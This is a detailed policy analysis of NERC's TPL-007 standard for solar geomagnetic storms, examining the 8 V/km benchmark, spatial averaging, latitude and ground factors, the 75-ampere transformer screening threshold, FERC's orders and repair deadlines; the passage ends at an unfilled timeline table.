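Averaging the electric field over a region hides local peaks. If a region is divided into sixteen equal squares, with a field of 4 V/km in fifteen of them and 12 V/km in the last, the average is 4.5 V/km. That is close to the field in most of the region but far below the field in the last square. Real storms can be more uneven. On 30 October 2003, readings at one station in northern Europe implied a field of 5.7 V/km, while the average over its group of stations was 1.5 V/km.

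The team averaged the field because it wanted a test for collapse. A collapse requires a large number of transformers to saturate at once, and a peak 100 or 200 km across reaches only a few of them. To check this, the team divided a model of part of the North American grid, 500 km on each side, into 25 squares. It multiplied the field by 2.5 in one square at a time and calculated the currents throughout the network. Each time, the current changed by more than 10 amperes per phase in only a small set of transformers. NERC concluded that local peaks did not warrant further consideration in network studies. The trade associations added that a benchmark built on local peaks would make customers pay for protection against a storm that peaks everywhere at once, which doesn't occur.

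This is a good argument about collapse but a much weaker one about damage. A transformer under the local peak heats up according to the current flowing through it, regardless of the regional average. NERC's best reply is that a local peak lasts only two to five minutes, while the parts of a transformer that overheat respond over five to twenty minutes. Even for collapse, the location of the affected equipment matters as well as the number of transformers. Quebec's grid collapsed after seven compensators shut down, so a few machines in the wrong place can matter more than hundreds elsewhere.

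The size of the squares was also open to challenge. A smaller square would generally have produced a higher average, because it would have included less of the calmer area around each peak. NERC defended 500 km as the right scale for system-wide effects.

Other critics objected to the data. The Foundation for Resilient Societies wanted the team to use American and Canadian readings, and predicted that these would show a hundred-year storm far stronger than NERC's. Kappenman listed cases in which NERC's method predicted less current than instruments on real transformers had recorded. The team had a practical reason to use European readings, but only once it had decided to average, since averaging requires many stations close together and American observatories are far apart.

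### Rival numbers

NERC's own 2012 interim report cited the highest of the main alternatives, a hundred-year peak of 20 V/km. *Generation of 100-year geomagnetically induced current scenarios*, by Pulkkinen, Bernabeu and Eichner (2011), was the source of that figure. It estimated 20 V/km for high latitudes with poorly conducting ground, and 5 V/km where the ground conducts well. The three researchers did not average across regions, and they too extended the data by eye. All three later co-wrote the 2015 journal article that NERC cited in defence of averaging. The difference between 20 and 8 V/km therefore has more to do with what they chose to measure than with a dispute between rival groups.

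In an independent check at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Review of the GMD Benchmark Event in TPL-007-1*, Backhaus and Rivera (2015) reworked the European data station by station, without spatial averaging. They also objected to the team's counting each ten-second reading separately. A peak in the field builds up and dies away over a couple of minutes, so several readings in a row belong to the same peak. Counting them separately adds many middling values from its rise and fall, which makes the highest values look rarer than they are.

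Backhaus and Rivera kept only readings that were the highest within two minutes on either side. They then solved for E*, the field that such a peak should exceed once in a hundred years:

∫ f(E) dE, taken from E* to infinity, = τ / T

Here f is the probability distribution of the peaks, τ is two minutes and T is a hundred years, so the right-hand side is about one in 26 million. The results for eight stations ranged from 8.4 to 16.6 V/km, with a mean of 13.2.

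Backhaus and Rivera's criticism of the counting is fair for the curves that the team extended by eye, but weaker against the extreme value analysis in NERC's 2016 paper, which used daily maximums. They also extended their own data with a power law, the kind of assumption that Roodman thought had inflated Riley's estimate of the odds of a great storm. So their 13.2 V/km is a reasonable estimate of a local peak, though perhaps a high one, and it doesn't show that 8 V/km is wrong as a regional average.

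Backhaus and Rivera's finding about latitude is harder to dismiss. NERC's latitude factor fits data from about a dozen large storms. They sorted 122 storms from 1980 to 2011 by strength and found that the factor was about right for moderately strong storms and too high for weak ones. But in a group of seven stronger storms, the magnetic field at about 52 degrees geomagnetic latitude, near New York City, changed on average twice as fast as the factor implies. In the two strongest, it changed 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast. They suspected that the electrojet, the electric current in the upper atmosphere that causes most of the disturbance, moves towards the equator in a great storm. One of their reviewers, a space physicist at the laboratory, confirmed that it typically does.

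Nine storms is a small sample, and Backhaus and Rivera discarded the two strongest before recommending a correction. They proposed doubling the factor at middle latitudes until someone built a physical model of how the electrojet moves. Earlier work also suggested that small errors would matter most at middle latitudes. In the published version of the 20 V/km study, Pulkkinen, Bernabeu and colleagues (2012) found signs of a boundary near 50 degrees, with fields about ten times weaker on the side nearer the equator. If a severe storm pushes such a boundary south, a utility near Philadelphia could be exposed to the stronger fields.

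FERC records that Roodman, who had found Kappenman's estimates too high, called the benchmark "appropriately conservative in magnitude", except perhaps in the far south. He objected that NERC's storm has the same strength and direction across a whole region, while the data show hot spots inside a larger and weaker field. The current in a particular transformer depends on how the field varies across the region as well as on its peak strength, so a company could pass the benchmark test and still fail in a real storm with the same peak. Roodman recommended that FERC require companies to simulate a much larger array of storms.

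### FERC approves the number and orders a second look

In Order 830, issued in September 2016, FERC approved the 8 V/km benchmark and directed NERC to revise it so that it would not depend solely on averaged data.

FERC's best evidence against relying on averaging alone was the 2015 journal article that NERC had cited to defend it, which members of the drafting team had helped to write. The article called the choice of a 500-kilometre area "subjective", said that nobody had previously studied the statistics of regional fields, and described its own work as only a beginning. FERC concluded that too little was known about averaging, or about the right scale for it, to make it the only basis for the benchmark.

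NERC and the trade associations still got much of what they wanted. FERC agreed that applying the highest local value to a whole planning area could overstate the danger, and it did not forbid averaging. It was also not persuaded by the critics' case for a higher number. They had only speculated that American readings would give one, it wrote, and they disagreed about which historical storm to use as a model. Some wanted a Carrington-class benchmark, while another critic of NERC's figure thought Carrington was probably too rare to count as a hundred-year storm.

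FERC declined to choose a replacement figure. It had raised 20 V/km as a possibility in its 2015 proposal, but the Los Alamos results now suggested that this might be too high. The most promising alternative came from the trade associations, which had proposed, as a fallback, moving a local hot spot around the model of a planning area to see its effect. FERC said this might have merit if real data supported the size of the hot spot. It gave NERC 18 months to revise the benchmark so that companies could use the new version in their first full assessments.

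FERC was more cautious about latitude. It had asked whether NERC's factor was too low, citing a simulation in which strong fields reached the southern states and a report that twelve transformers in South Africa had failed after the storm of October 2003. NERC replied that the simulation used an immature model and a storm rarer than one in a hundred years, and that solar currents had not clearly caused the South African failures. FERC approved the factor and ordered more research. Backhaus himself had recommended this at a FERC conference in March 2016, arguing that NERC could refine the factor later.

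That was a reasonable decision in 2016, with so few severe storms on record. But it put the risk of error on the public, because the lower factor stayed in force while the research went on. The latitude table in TPL-007-4, which FERC approved in 2020, has the same values as the one in NERC's 2016 paper.

### The supplemental event

NERC kept the benchmark and added a second storm. Since TPL-007-2, companies have also had to assess their grids against a "supplemental" event with a reference peak of 12 V/km over a limited area.

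NERC's *Supplemental Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2017) explains the source of the 12 V/km figure. The team reanalysed the European station data with two more years added, using each station's readings separately instead of averaging them as before. All four of its statistical models gave a central estimate of about 7 V/km for the hundred-year peak. The upper limits of their 95 per cent confidence intervals were 11.4, 18, 11.9 and 11.7 V/km. The team preferred the last two models, which made better use of the data, and rounded their limits to 12.

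The storm's peak electric field was lowered during drafting. Notes of a drafting call in March 2017, published by NERC (2017), describe a working draft with a peak of 17 V/km. Three of the four models in the final paper support a limit of about 12 V/km, so the fact that a lower figure suited the companies is not enough to show that they pushed it down.

The central estimate of 7 also bears on the earlier dispute, because it means that by NERC's statistics even a local peak in a hundred-year storm would most likely be below 8 V/km. Backhaus and Rivera got a mean of 13.2 from largely the same stations. The disagreement is mostly over how fast very large values become rare, and roughly twenty years of data isn't enough to settle it.

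The supplemental peak covers about 100 km north to south and a longer distance east to west, and lasts two to five minutes. NERC lets companies apply the higher field across their whole area, apply it to one or more parts of the network and use the benchmark elsewhere, or adjust the benchmark by some other method. A company can therefore avoid the unrealistic assumption that the peak covers its whole area, but it could also put the peak over a sturdy part of its network and learn little. FERC had suggested centring the peak on equipment that becomes critical in a storm, but the attachment does not require this.

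For the utility near Philadelphia, the ground factor rises slightly, to 1.19, because the supplemental storm contains faster changes. The peak field becomes

12 × 0.3 × 1.19 = 4.3 V/km

This is about 1.5 times the benchmark. The table shows the rival estimates applied to the same utility and simple loop. Only the first two rows are binding.

| Reference storm | Calculation | Field (V/km) | Current (amperes per phase) |
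|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, benchmark | 8 × 0.3 × 1.17 | 2.8 | 47 |
| NERC, supplemental | 12 × 0.3 × 1.19 | 4.3 | 71 |
| Backhaus and Rivera, mean | 13.2 × 0.3 × 1.17 | 4.6 | 77 |
| Pulkkinen and colleagues, unaveraged peak | 20 × 0.3 × 1.17 | 7.0 | 117 |
| Backhaus and Rivera, mean with doubled latitude factor | 13.2 × 0.6 × 1.17 | 9.3 | 154 |

The supplemental event brings NERC's figure close to the Los Alamos mean, so the order narrowed the dispute over averaging but not the one over latitude. For this utility, doubling the latitude factor would add more than the supplemental event does. These differences affect which transformers an owner must study for heating, since no study is required if a transformer's current stays below 75 amperes per phase in the benchmark storm or 85 in the supplemental one.

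### What the ground surveys found

The most important later evidence concerns the ground. NERC's factors treat the rock beneath each region as a stack of flat, uniform layers, and a single region can stretch across several states. Backhaus and Rivera had already warned about this. For one layer under the Cascades and the Sierra Nevada, the published range of resistivity spanned nearly a factor of a thousand, and NERC's method used only the recommended value. In *Geoelectric hazard maps for the continental United States*, Love, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2016) instead used magnetotelluric surveys, in which a crew records the magnetic and electric fields at a site together to measure directly how strongly the ground responds. They described NERC's ground models as "of undetermined accuracy".

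These maps, from work led by the US Geological Survey (USGS), show that NERC's formula is too high for many places and much too low for a few. *Extreme-event geoelectric hazard maps* (Love and Bedrosian, 2018) puts the median hundred-year field for the surveyed parts of the country at 0.34 V/km for north-south magnetic variation and 0.23 for east-west. These figures cover only magnetic changes with a period of about four minutes, so they are not strictly comparable with NERC's peaks, but a typical site seems to face less than the benchmark implies. In northern Minnesota, however, the paper reports fields above 14 V/km, or 23 V/km for east-west variation, though the field just over 100 km away was less than 0.1 V/km. NERC's ground factor is at most 1 outside the Piedmont, so its formula can't give Minnesota more than 8 V/km, or 12 with the supplemental event.

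The contrast is as large in the Mid-Atlantic states, where far more people live. *Geoelectric Hazard Maps for the Mid-Atlantic United States* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) combined measurements from 61 survey sites with 32 years of readings from the observatory at Fredericksburg, Virginia. The resulting hundred-year fields range from 0.04 V/km in southern Pennsylvania to 24.29 V/km in central Virginia. At Fredericksburg's latitude, NERC's formula gives at most about 2.5 V/km for the benchmark event and 3.7 V/km for the supplemental event. The field at the worst site is nearly ten times the benchmark.

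The high values in Love and colleagues' hundred-year map come almost entirely from the rock, not from assuming an enormous storm. The map looks much like their reconstruction of March 1989, when by their calculation the field near Richmond reached about 20 V/km. The role of geology weakens the defence of averaging. Smoothing makes some sense for a peak caused by currents overhead, which is brief and may occur anywhere, but a peak caused by geology returns in the same place with every storm. NERC's drafting team warned in its paper against confusing the two kinds of peak, but its regional ground factors smooth out both.

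Transformers are affected by the voltage along a whole transmission line. A field of 24 V/km at one site may not extend along the line, because the field can vary with the ground within a few dozen kilometres. *A 100-year geoelectric hazard analysis for the U.S. high-voltage power grid* (Lucas et al., 2020) therefore calculated voltages for 17,258 lines, using 84 storms and 1,079 survey sites. The hundred-year fields at those sites ranged from 0.02 to 27.2 V/km, according to a summary in *Comparison of the modelled geoelectric fields of the Carrington and Halloween storms* (Viljanen, 2026).

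Critics were therefore right to demand American data, though it did not support their prediction that the benchmark was too low everywhere. The benchmark is far too low in some places and far too high in others. Most of the error comes from the ground factors, which drew less attention in the argument over Order 830 than the 8 V/km figure did.

Companies could correct much of this now. EIJournal's *USGS Electrical Conductivity Map* (2024) reported that the surveyors finished the first nationwide survey of the ground's conductivity in 2024. TPL-007-4 allows a planner to replace NERC's ground factor with a better model if it documents the reasons, but does not require the replacement. A company on ground that conducts well has a reason to use the new data, because its calculated risk will fall, while a company in central Virginia has a reason to stay with NERC's table.

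### The storms of 2024 and 1859

In May 2024 the strongest solar storm in twenty years let engineers compare the scaling factors with measured currents. Wilkerson (2025), in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, found that a linear relationship to NERC's latitude and ground factors gives a fair estimate of the highest current at each site. The factors are therefore useful for ranking places by risk, but this finding is little evidence of whether 8 V/km is the right starting point or how accurate the latitude factor would be in a stronger storm. Viljanen notes that the same storm drove up to 30 amperes through a substation in Mexico at a geomagnetic latitude of about 28 degrees, well inside the zone where NERC's factor is at its minimum.

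Viljanen, a co-author of the 2015 article that NERC had used to defend averaging, has since studied the electric fields that a storm like the Carrington event of 1859 might produce. The study took an existing computer simulation of the 1859 storm, moved its most intense area over Scandinavia and Finland, and calculated the field with a three-dimensional model of the ground. The peak field was on average 6.7 times as high as in the storm of October 2003, and between 1.4 and 20.4 times as high at individual points. The 2003 storm is among the strongest in the data from which NERC's team extrapolated.

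The simulated storm also caused extreme disturbances over an area as large as a continent, whereas the worst disturbances in measured storms tend to be local. The solar wind caused them by squeezing the earth's magnetic field and then releasing it. If a real storm can do this, averaging over 500 km would barely lower the peak, and the main reason for treating local and regional fields separately would not apply to the storms that people fear most.

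The simulation matches a magnetic record made in India in 1859 fairly well but does not match the surviving readings from other places, and its designers warned against treating it as an accurate reconstruction. NERC can also answer that a storm of this kind probably occurs less than once in a hundred years, so the benchmark excludes it by design. But the odds are very uncertain, and Viljanen cites an estimate of about 10 per cent per decade for a Carrington-class storm, which would make it roughly a hundred-year event.

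## Deciding which transformers must be checked

A company that has simulated the benchmark storm knows roughly how much current would flow through each of its large transformers. TPL-007 requires it to study a transformer's heating only if the modelled current reaches 75 amperes per phase. Transformers below this screening threshold are still included in the network study, which tests for voltage collapse, so the threshold matters mainly for lasting damage from overheating.

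### From volts per kilometre to amperes

In the simple loop described earlier, if E is the field along the line, L the line's length and R the total resistance, the current in each of the three phases is

I = (E × L) / (3 × R)

With 100 kilometres of line and a resistance of 2 ohms, this comes to 16.7 amperes per phase for every volt per kilometre, so the field has to reach 4.5 V/km before the current reaches 75 amperes. The utility near Philadelphia does not have to study heating, because its current in the benchmark storm is 47 amperes, below the 75-ampere threshold. If the threshold were 15 amperes, a field of 0.9 V/km would be enough to require a study.

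Real transformers connect to several lines that run in different directions. NERC's *Screening Criterion for Transformer Thermal Impact Assessment*, the December 2014 paper that justifies the threshold, gives the general formula:

I = E × (a × sin φ + b × cos φ)

Here φ is the direction of the field, measured from north. The numbers a and b are the currents per phase that a field of 1 V/km would drive through that transformer if the field pointed east and north, respectively. They come from a model of the whole network. If a is 12 and b is 16, a field in the worst direction drives 20 amperes per phase for each volt per kilometre, and the transformer reaches the threshold at 3.75 V/km.

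Many large units are autotransformers, in which the high- and low-voltage circuits share part of one winding, so different parts of the winding carry different currents. NERC's *Transformer Thermal Impact Assessment* (2016) combines these currents into one "effective" current. In a 345/138-kilovolt unit with 60 amperes in the high-voltage part and 30 in the shared part, the effective current is 48 amperes.

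### How 15 amperes became 75

Popik, Baker and Harris sharply criticized how the threshold was set in comments they filed with FERC for the Foundation for Resilient Societies in 2015, reprinted in *Electric Reliability Standards for Solar Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2017). They write that early drafts had a threshold of 15 amperes, which industry voters refused to pass. They say the industry then found tests of just three transformer designs and extrapolated from these to exempt every design up to 75 amperes.

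NERC's records support this sequence of events. NERC's *Ballot Results* (2014) show a weighted vote of 55.77 per cent for the draft in July, well short of the two-thirds it needed. In early October, with the threshold still at 15, NERC recorded 57.95 per cent. The drafting team raised the threshold later that month. In November the vote was 77.29 per cent, according to NERC, and in the final ballot in December NERC counted 78.05 per cent. (The Foundation's comments mention three ballots at 15 amperes in one place and two in another. Two is right.)

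NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (August 2014) reported that, in the first round of written comments, those who addressed the threshold agreed with 15 amperes and the reasons for it, except that they wanted a higher figure for three-phase transformers. The drafting team thought a higher figure was probably right for one type of three-phase unit, but it kept 15 amperes because it had too little test data to justify another number.

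Two months later the team raised the threshold fivefold for every type. In its October replies, NERC cited advice from transformer manufacturers and the workload, saying that the higher threshold and a new simplified method "should dramatically reduce the number of transformers requiring more detailed analysis". PPL, a group of utilities and generating companies, had complained that it had no manufacturers' data on how its transformers would respond to induced current. It expected each study to take the manufacturer several days and cost several thousand dollars. If each took five days, 500 studies would keep eleven engineers busy for about a year. That looks manageable over the four years the draft allowed, at least for one region. Missing data on old units was probably a harder problem than the workload.

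The Foundation's inference is reasonable, though the ballots can't prove that the threshold decided the vote. Companies had also objected to the treatment of underground cables and to planners' power to call for expensive repairs, and NERC's filing deadline was getting close. But when the team gave companies an extra year to comply and doubled the time for heating studies after the July ballot, support rose by only two points. It rose by nineteen after the team cut the number of studies.

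New evidence does not easily explain the change either. The newest of the three sources of test data that the December paper relies on dates from April 2014, four months before the team said it lacked the data for a higher figure. Manufacturers may have given the team information that it did not publish. If they did not, then either the team's analysis changed or its willingness to rely on that analysis did.

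### What the tests could support

NERC used thermal models of three transformers to calculate how hot their metal parts would get in the benchmark storm. It assumed each transformer was already at full load, with its oil at 80 °C. At 75 amperes, the hottest metal reached between 104 and 150 °C. A guide from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, suggests a limit of 200 °C for such parts in a short emergency.

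For one of the three, the measurements stopped far below 75 amperes. Popik and colleagues looked up the original test and found that the transformer had carried no load. The testers had injected 5 amperes for two hours and then 16.7 amperes for one minute. The published slope from this test is 15.6 °C per 5 amperes, and NERC's model extends it in a straight line to higher currents. A steady 15 amperes would then heat the metal by 47 °C to a total of 127 °C, below the guide's 140 °C limit for normal operation. A steady 75 amperes would heat it by 234 °C, far past any limit. NERC's figure for 75 amperes is much lower because the peaks in the benchmark storm are short and metal heats slowly. So on this model 15 amperes would be safe for any duration, but 75 amperes is safe only if a real storm's peaks are about as brief as the benchmark's.

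NERC had reasons to call its method conservative. Extending the line probably overstates the heating, because another of the three transformers heated less per ampere as its steel saturated. NERC also compared the momentary peak temperature with the limit, without allowing for how briefly the peak lasts. The Foundation called it absurd to apply results from a few designs to all designs. NERC replied that it had used single-phase units and that some other types are less susceptible. This is a fair reply about the shape of the core, but it does not cover age and condition, which NERC left owners free to consider.

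The threshold also rests on the claim that steel parts, not windings, limit what a transformer can withstand in a storm, but at Salem in 1989 the windings melted. Nor does a heating threshold cover vibration, which Popik and colleagues say begins at lower currents. They describe a case at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in November 1998, when a bolt came loose inside a transformer around the time of a moderate storm. A low-voltage winding melted, and the plant was out of service for twelve days. Seabrook's engineers blamed a badly made bolt, and NERC's team dismissed the event as anecdotal. A single case is weak evidence, but NERC's own report on the 1989 storm lists noise or vibration at several other sites.

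### The 2016 correction

In April 2016, while FERC was still considering the standard, NERC told it that the graph behind the 75-ampere threshold, in one of the supporting papers, might need a minor revision. In the corrected version, NERC put the hottest metal at 160 to 172 °C instead of 104 to 150. The oil was at 80 °C, so the upper estimate of the metal's temperature rise above the oil went from 70 to 92 degrees. The original paper had understated that rise by about a quarter. In its table, the metal did not reach 172 °C until the current reached 140 amperes.

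NERC left the threshold at 75 amperes. Its 2014 paper had said that 150 °C "falls well below" the 200 °C limit, and the corrected paper said that 172 °C "remains well below" it. That is true of the limit for short emergencies, arguably the right one for a solar storm, but the same guide's limit for long emergencies is 160 °C, which the new figure exceeds. The 2014 paper also mentions lowering the limit to 180 °C for a transformer in poor condition, which would leave a margin of only 8 degrees. NERC might well have chosen 75 amperes even with the right figures, but an error this large would normally have moved a threshold derived from a fixed safety margin. In NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016), the power cooperatives' group ACES welcomed the correction but thought NERC had missed an opportunity to revise the standard.

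FERC found that the corrected paper gave an adequate technical basis for the threshold. The main opposing evidence came from C. T. Gaunt, an engineer who had studied the South African transformer failures of 2003. Gaunt argued that damage begins well below 75 amperes and recommended a threshold of 15. FERC called this evidence inconclusive, noting that Gaunt had been unable to build an exact model of the power system at the time of the storm. That was fair, but the case for 75 amperes also depended on extrapolation. Gaunt argued that, given the uncertainty, 75 was too high until companies kept better records of transformer failures. FERC instead approved 75 and ordered more research into the threshold and into heating from harmonics. In October 2017 NERC was still defending 75 amperes, saying the figure came from the most conservative thermal models known.

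The supplemental event has a threshold of 85 amperes. A somewhat higher threshold makes sense for a short peak because the metal has less time to heat. But the peak field is 50 per cent higher than in the benchmark, while the threshold is only 13 per cent higher. Where a company applies the supplemental peak, the threshold should therefore cover transformers that carry more than about 57 amperes in the benchmark storm.

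### How few transformers qualified

Frank Koza, who chaired NERC's drafting team, worked for PJM, which runs the grid across an area from Illinois to New Jersey. In April 2015 he presented PJM's results for the benchmark storm. Two transformers exceeded 75 amperes, and a third reached just over 74. Popik and colleagues compared this with about 560 extra-high-voltage transformers, a figure they took from Kappenman's study of the states that roughly match PJM's territory. Kappenman had estimated that about 330 of these were at risk, but he assumed a stronger storm as well as a lower threshold, 30 amperes, so the difference in thresholds explains only part of the gap.

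Salem's transformers were among those that PJM's owners did not have to study. The unit that failed in 1989 was replaced long ago, and its failure is little evidence of how vulnerable the replacement is. But the old unit would also have been exempt at the same modelled current, because the threshold ignores a transformer's design and history.

Maine has better figures, because Central Maine Power published the modelled current in each transformer for a study requested by the state's utilities commission. In NERC's benchmark storm, one transformer out of 15 needed a heating study, and its current exceeded the threshold by one ampere. At 20 V/km, eight would have needed one. Popik and colleagues present this increase as the effect of a more prudent benchmark, but they treat 20 V/km as the field in Maine, while NERC's 8 V/km is a reference value that scales down to 4.53 V/km there. Scaled the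 same way, a 20 V/km reference storm would produce about 11.3 V/km in Maine.

Current is proportional to the field, so the utility's figures can be scaled to other combinations. The last column is the number of transformers that would need a heating study.

| Storm | Field in Maine (V/km) | Threshold (amperes per phase) | Transformers, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC benchmark | 4.53 | 75 | 1 |
| NERC benchmark, early threshold | 4.53 | 15 | 8 |
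| NERC supplemental, applied everywhere | about 6.8 | 85 | 2 |
| 20 V/km reference, scaled to Maine | about 11.3 | 75 | 6 |
| 20 V/km in Maine itself | 20 | 75 | 8 |

In NERC's benchmark storm, the original 15-ampere threshold would have picked out the same eight transformers that the 75-ampere threshold picks out in a storm more than four times as strong. The choice of threshold mattered less in Wisconsin. None of the American Transmission Company's 62 transformers there reached 75 amperes at 2 V/km, roughly NERC's benchmark for the area, and by the company's figures only about three would have reached 15.

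### The crash-test analogy

Popik and colleagues explain their objection with an analogy to car safety. A regulator lets car makers define a high-speed crash, and they choose 50 miles an hour by averaging the speeds on every kind of road. Based on tests of three models, they also decide that any car protects its passengers in crashes at up to 75 miles an hour, so no car needs airbags. The trick is easy to see because both numbers are in miles per hour.

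The story is right about the logic and the units, but it assumes the point in dispute. It is well established that people die in crashes below 75 miles an hour, but nobody has settled how often transformers fail below 75 amperes. If they almost never do, a screen that exempts nearly all of them is working properly, and the low counts can't show whether that is the case. The same storm also drives very different currents through different transformers, so a few do exceed the threshold. The story also makes the standard look stronger than it is in one respect, because a car that failed would get airbags, while a transformer that exceeds 75 amperes only gets a study.

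Popik and colleagues also multiplied the standard's assumptions together, but their conclusion that it could be 143 or even 2,000 times too lenient is not credible. They compared the lowest latitude and ground factors in NERC's tables with much higher ones, as if NERC applied its lowest factors everywhere, and they counted a change from 75 to 45 amperes as a factor of three, when it is a factor of 1.7.

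But they were right that the effects of the storm and the threshold multiply. Whether a transformer needs a heating study depends only on the ratio between the two, so raising the threshold fivefold selects the same transformers as making the storm five times weaker. When the drafting team raised the threshold from 15 amperes to 75, it shortened the list as much as if it had kept 15 and cut the benchmark from 8 V/km to 1.6. The network study, and the heating calculation for any transformer still on the list, would still use the full storm. Popik and colleagues put the field in Quebec in 1989 at about 2 V/km. A proposal to plan for a storm weaker than the 1989 one would have caused an outcry, and FERC would have struggled to approve it.

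A severe scenario can therefore lead to very little action if the trigger for acting on it is lenient enough, so anyone judging how demanding such a rule is needs to consider both numbers together. Outsiders mostly couldn't do this for the solar-storm standard, because converting volts per kilometre into amperes requires a and b for every transformer, and these come from network data that utilities keep confidential. Utilities also kept many of their readings of actual storm currents confidential. The PJM result became public because Koza showed it on a slide at a workshop. Popik and colleagues asked FERC to make every utility publish four counts each year: how many extra-high-voltage transformers it owned, how many it had studied for heating, how many needed protection, and what kind of protection it had chosen. An attacker could not identify the weak transformers from totals like these.

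## Repair deadlines, monitoring data and enforcement

A company whose network fails in the simulated benchmark storm must write a corrective action plan. The first version of the standard, TPL-007-1, gave no deadline for finishing the plan or carrying it out. NERC's glossary defines such a plan as a list of actions with a timetable, so each company would have set its own deadlines.

### What counts as failing

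The standard's final text, in NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2020), sets three conditions for passing. In the simulated storm, the voltage must not collapse, failures must not cascade across the grid, and the grid must not break up into uncontrolled islands. The planner also has to allow for harmonics knocking out equipment that supports the voltage, as they did in Quebec in 1989.

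A company can still pass if it loses power plants in the simulation or plans to cut off some customers during the storm. In the benchmark storm it should minimize these cuts, but the standard sets no numerical limit. The allowance makes sense because cutting off one city for an evening is much better than letting a whole region collapse, but it means a grid can comply fully and still leave many people without power.

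None of the three conditions concerns transformer temperature. An owner whose transformer reaches 75 amperes per phase must study its heating, describe any "suggested actions", and send the study to the planner within two years. But a repair plan is required only if the network fails the test. If a heating study predicted that a storm would ruin a transformer, that alone would not require the owner to protect it. The owner would still want to avoid losing the transformer, but it had that incentive before the standard existed.

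### One year, two years, four years

In 2015 FERC proposed three deadlines. A company would have one year after its assessment to finish a repair plan. It would then have two years for measures that need no new hardware, such as operating procedures, and four years for hardware.

NERC replied that it expected companies to decide on repairs during their assessments anyway. FERC took this as an admission that the standard had no clear deadline. NERC also argued that short deadlines could push companies into quick fixes when slower ones would work better. American Electric Power, a large utility, asked for two years to write a plan. It thought a company in a hurry would fix only the solar-storm problem and miss improvements to its system that would also solve other problems.

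These worries were reasonable, because FERC itself acknowledged that companies had little experience installing such equipment. But the industry was divided. The trade associations and the Bonneville Power Administration accepted deadlines if companies could ask for extensions. Emprimus, which developed a device for blocking induced current and so stood to gain, wanted companies to finish a quarter of their hardware repairs each year.

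In Order 830, FERC adopted its original deadlines, which let a company leave all of its hardware work until the fifth year after the assessment, when its next assessment is also due. Emprimus's proposal would have prevented this delay.

FERC also promised that companies could recover the prudent costs of complying, in practice by charging customers. It later declined to extend this promise to voluntary measures beyond the standard, though it would consider individual requests. A utility that wants more protection than NERC requires therefore risks being unable to recover the extra cost.

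### Whether a local peak should lead to repairs

NERC put the three deadlines into TPL-007-2, which it filed in January 2018, but applied them only to failures in the benchmark storm. If a grid suffered cascading failures in the supplemental event, the stronger local storm, the company had to evaluate "possible actions" but did not have to take any. In May 2018 FERC proposed to require repairs for the supplemental event as well.

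APPA, EEI, ELCON, LPPC and NRECA argued against this in *Comments of the American Public Power Association, the Edison Electric Institute*. ELCON represents large industrial users, and the other four associations represent utilities. All five argued that a local peak might damage individual transformers but was unlikely to start a cascading blackout, and that the law is meant to keep the grid running, not to protect each piece of equipment. They also thought scientists had observed too few local peaks to know how large an area one covers. Modelling a peak was still largely manual work.

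They also doubted that the hardware was ready. They knew of only one device in service on the grid that blocked induced current, and it was installed on a single remote transformer in Wisconsin. Only one supplier made it. Nobody had tested it in a strong storm or tried it on a transformer that connects a power plant to the grid.

The point about hardware is a good argument for allowing more time, but the point about cascades is much weaker, because a company needs a repair plan only if its simulation ends in collapse, cascading or break-up. If local peaks almost never cause these outcomes, almost every company will pass and the requirement will cost very little.

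NERC made a better objection, which was that it expected many planners to apply the local peak to their whole area because that was simplest. Networks that would survive a real storm would then fail the test, and the supplemental event would in practice replace the benchmark. While NERC was redrafting the standard, one commenter wrote that requiring repairs for the more extreme storm would make the benchmark study unnecessary, and proposed a single assessment instead (NERC 2019).

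In *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), usually called Order 851, FERC answered that planners did not have to apply the peak so widely. It added that planners had hardly used the new modelling tools because no rule had required them to, and that NERC had not claimed the tools could not do the job. The size of a local peak was uncertain, but the 500-kilometre square behind the benchmark was also a subjective choice.

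NERC had also argued that storm procedures under EOP-010-1, together with repairs for the benchmark storm, would deal with much of the problem. FERC accepted that they might help, but EOP-010-1 does not cover power plant owners, and some weaknesses need more than a procedure. Under NERC's text, a company could conclude that a repair was necessary and still have no duty to make it. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs hydroelectric dams, wrote that looking for weaknesses is not cost-effective unless somebody then fixes them.

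NERC and most industry commenters wanted FERC to wait for more research. FERC noted that the relevant study was due by the end of 2019, before NERC would have to submit new text, and ordered NERC to require the repairs.

### Who could extend a deadline

TPL-007-2 also let a company extend its own repair deadlines if "situations beyond the control" of the company delayed the work. NERC's examples included slow permits, long waits for equipment and difficulty acquiring land. The company had to document its reasons and update the plan every year, but it did not need anyone's permission.

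NERC said that it and the regional bodies would check afterwards whether a delay was reasonable. It also said that a formal approval process would create paperwork and perhaps more delay. The trade associations, which had earlier supported case-by-case approval, now asked FERC to keep the latitude that NERC's text gave companies.

FERC broadly agreed with NERC about what counted as a good reason to delay a repair, but it wanted someone to judge the reason before the delay began. A later penalty would not undo the years a company had left a known weakness unrepaired. FERC's position was stronger, particularly because long waits are normal for the largest transformers, so many companies could have claimed an extension.

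TPL-007-4 includes both changes that FERC ordered. A company that cannot meet a deadline must ask NERC or its regional body for more time, explain why the cause is beyond its control and propose a new timetable. Under NERC's draft procedure, *TPL-007-4 CAP Extension Request Review Process* (2019), staff from NERC and the regional body review each request together. The industry passed the standard with 78.95 per cent of the weighted vote in November 2019, after one round of formal comments, and FERC approved it in March 2020.

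The rule the industry preferred survives in an option for Canada, where FERC has no authority. Under this option, a company may still revise its own timetable. The two- and four-year deadlines also don't start until the company has any regulatory approvals it needs, so the option may partly reflect how Canadian regulators work. Even so, comparing it with the American text is a good way to see what FERC's oversight changed.

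### Fourteen years from order to hardware

NERC's draft schedule, *Implementation Plan Project 2019-01 Modifications to TPL-007-3* (2019), gave companies until 1 January 2023 to finish their first full assessments, a year later than under TPL-007-1, and until 1 January 2024 to write repair plans. ISO-NE (2022), which runs New England's grid, was working to the same dates. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2024) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, confirms that the requirement for repair plans took effect on schedule.

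Times in the table run from 16 May 2013, when FERC issued Order 779. The last two dates apply to a company that took all the time allowed and received no extension.

| Step | Latest date | Time since Order 779 |
|---|---|---|
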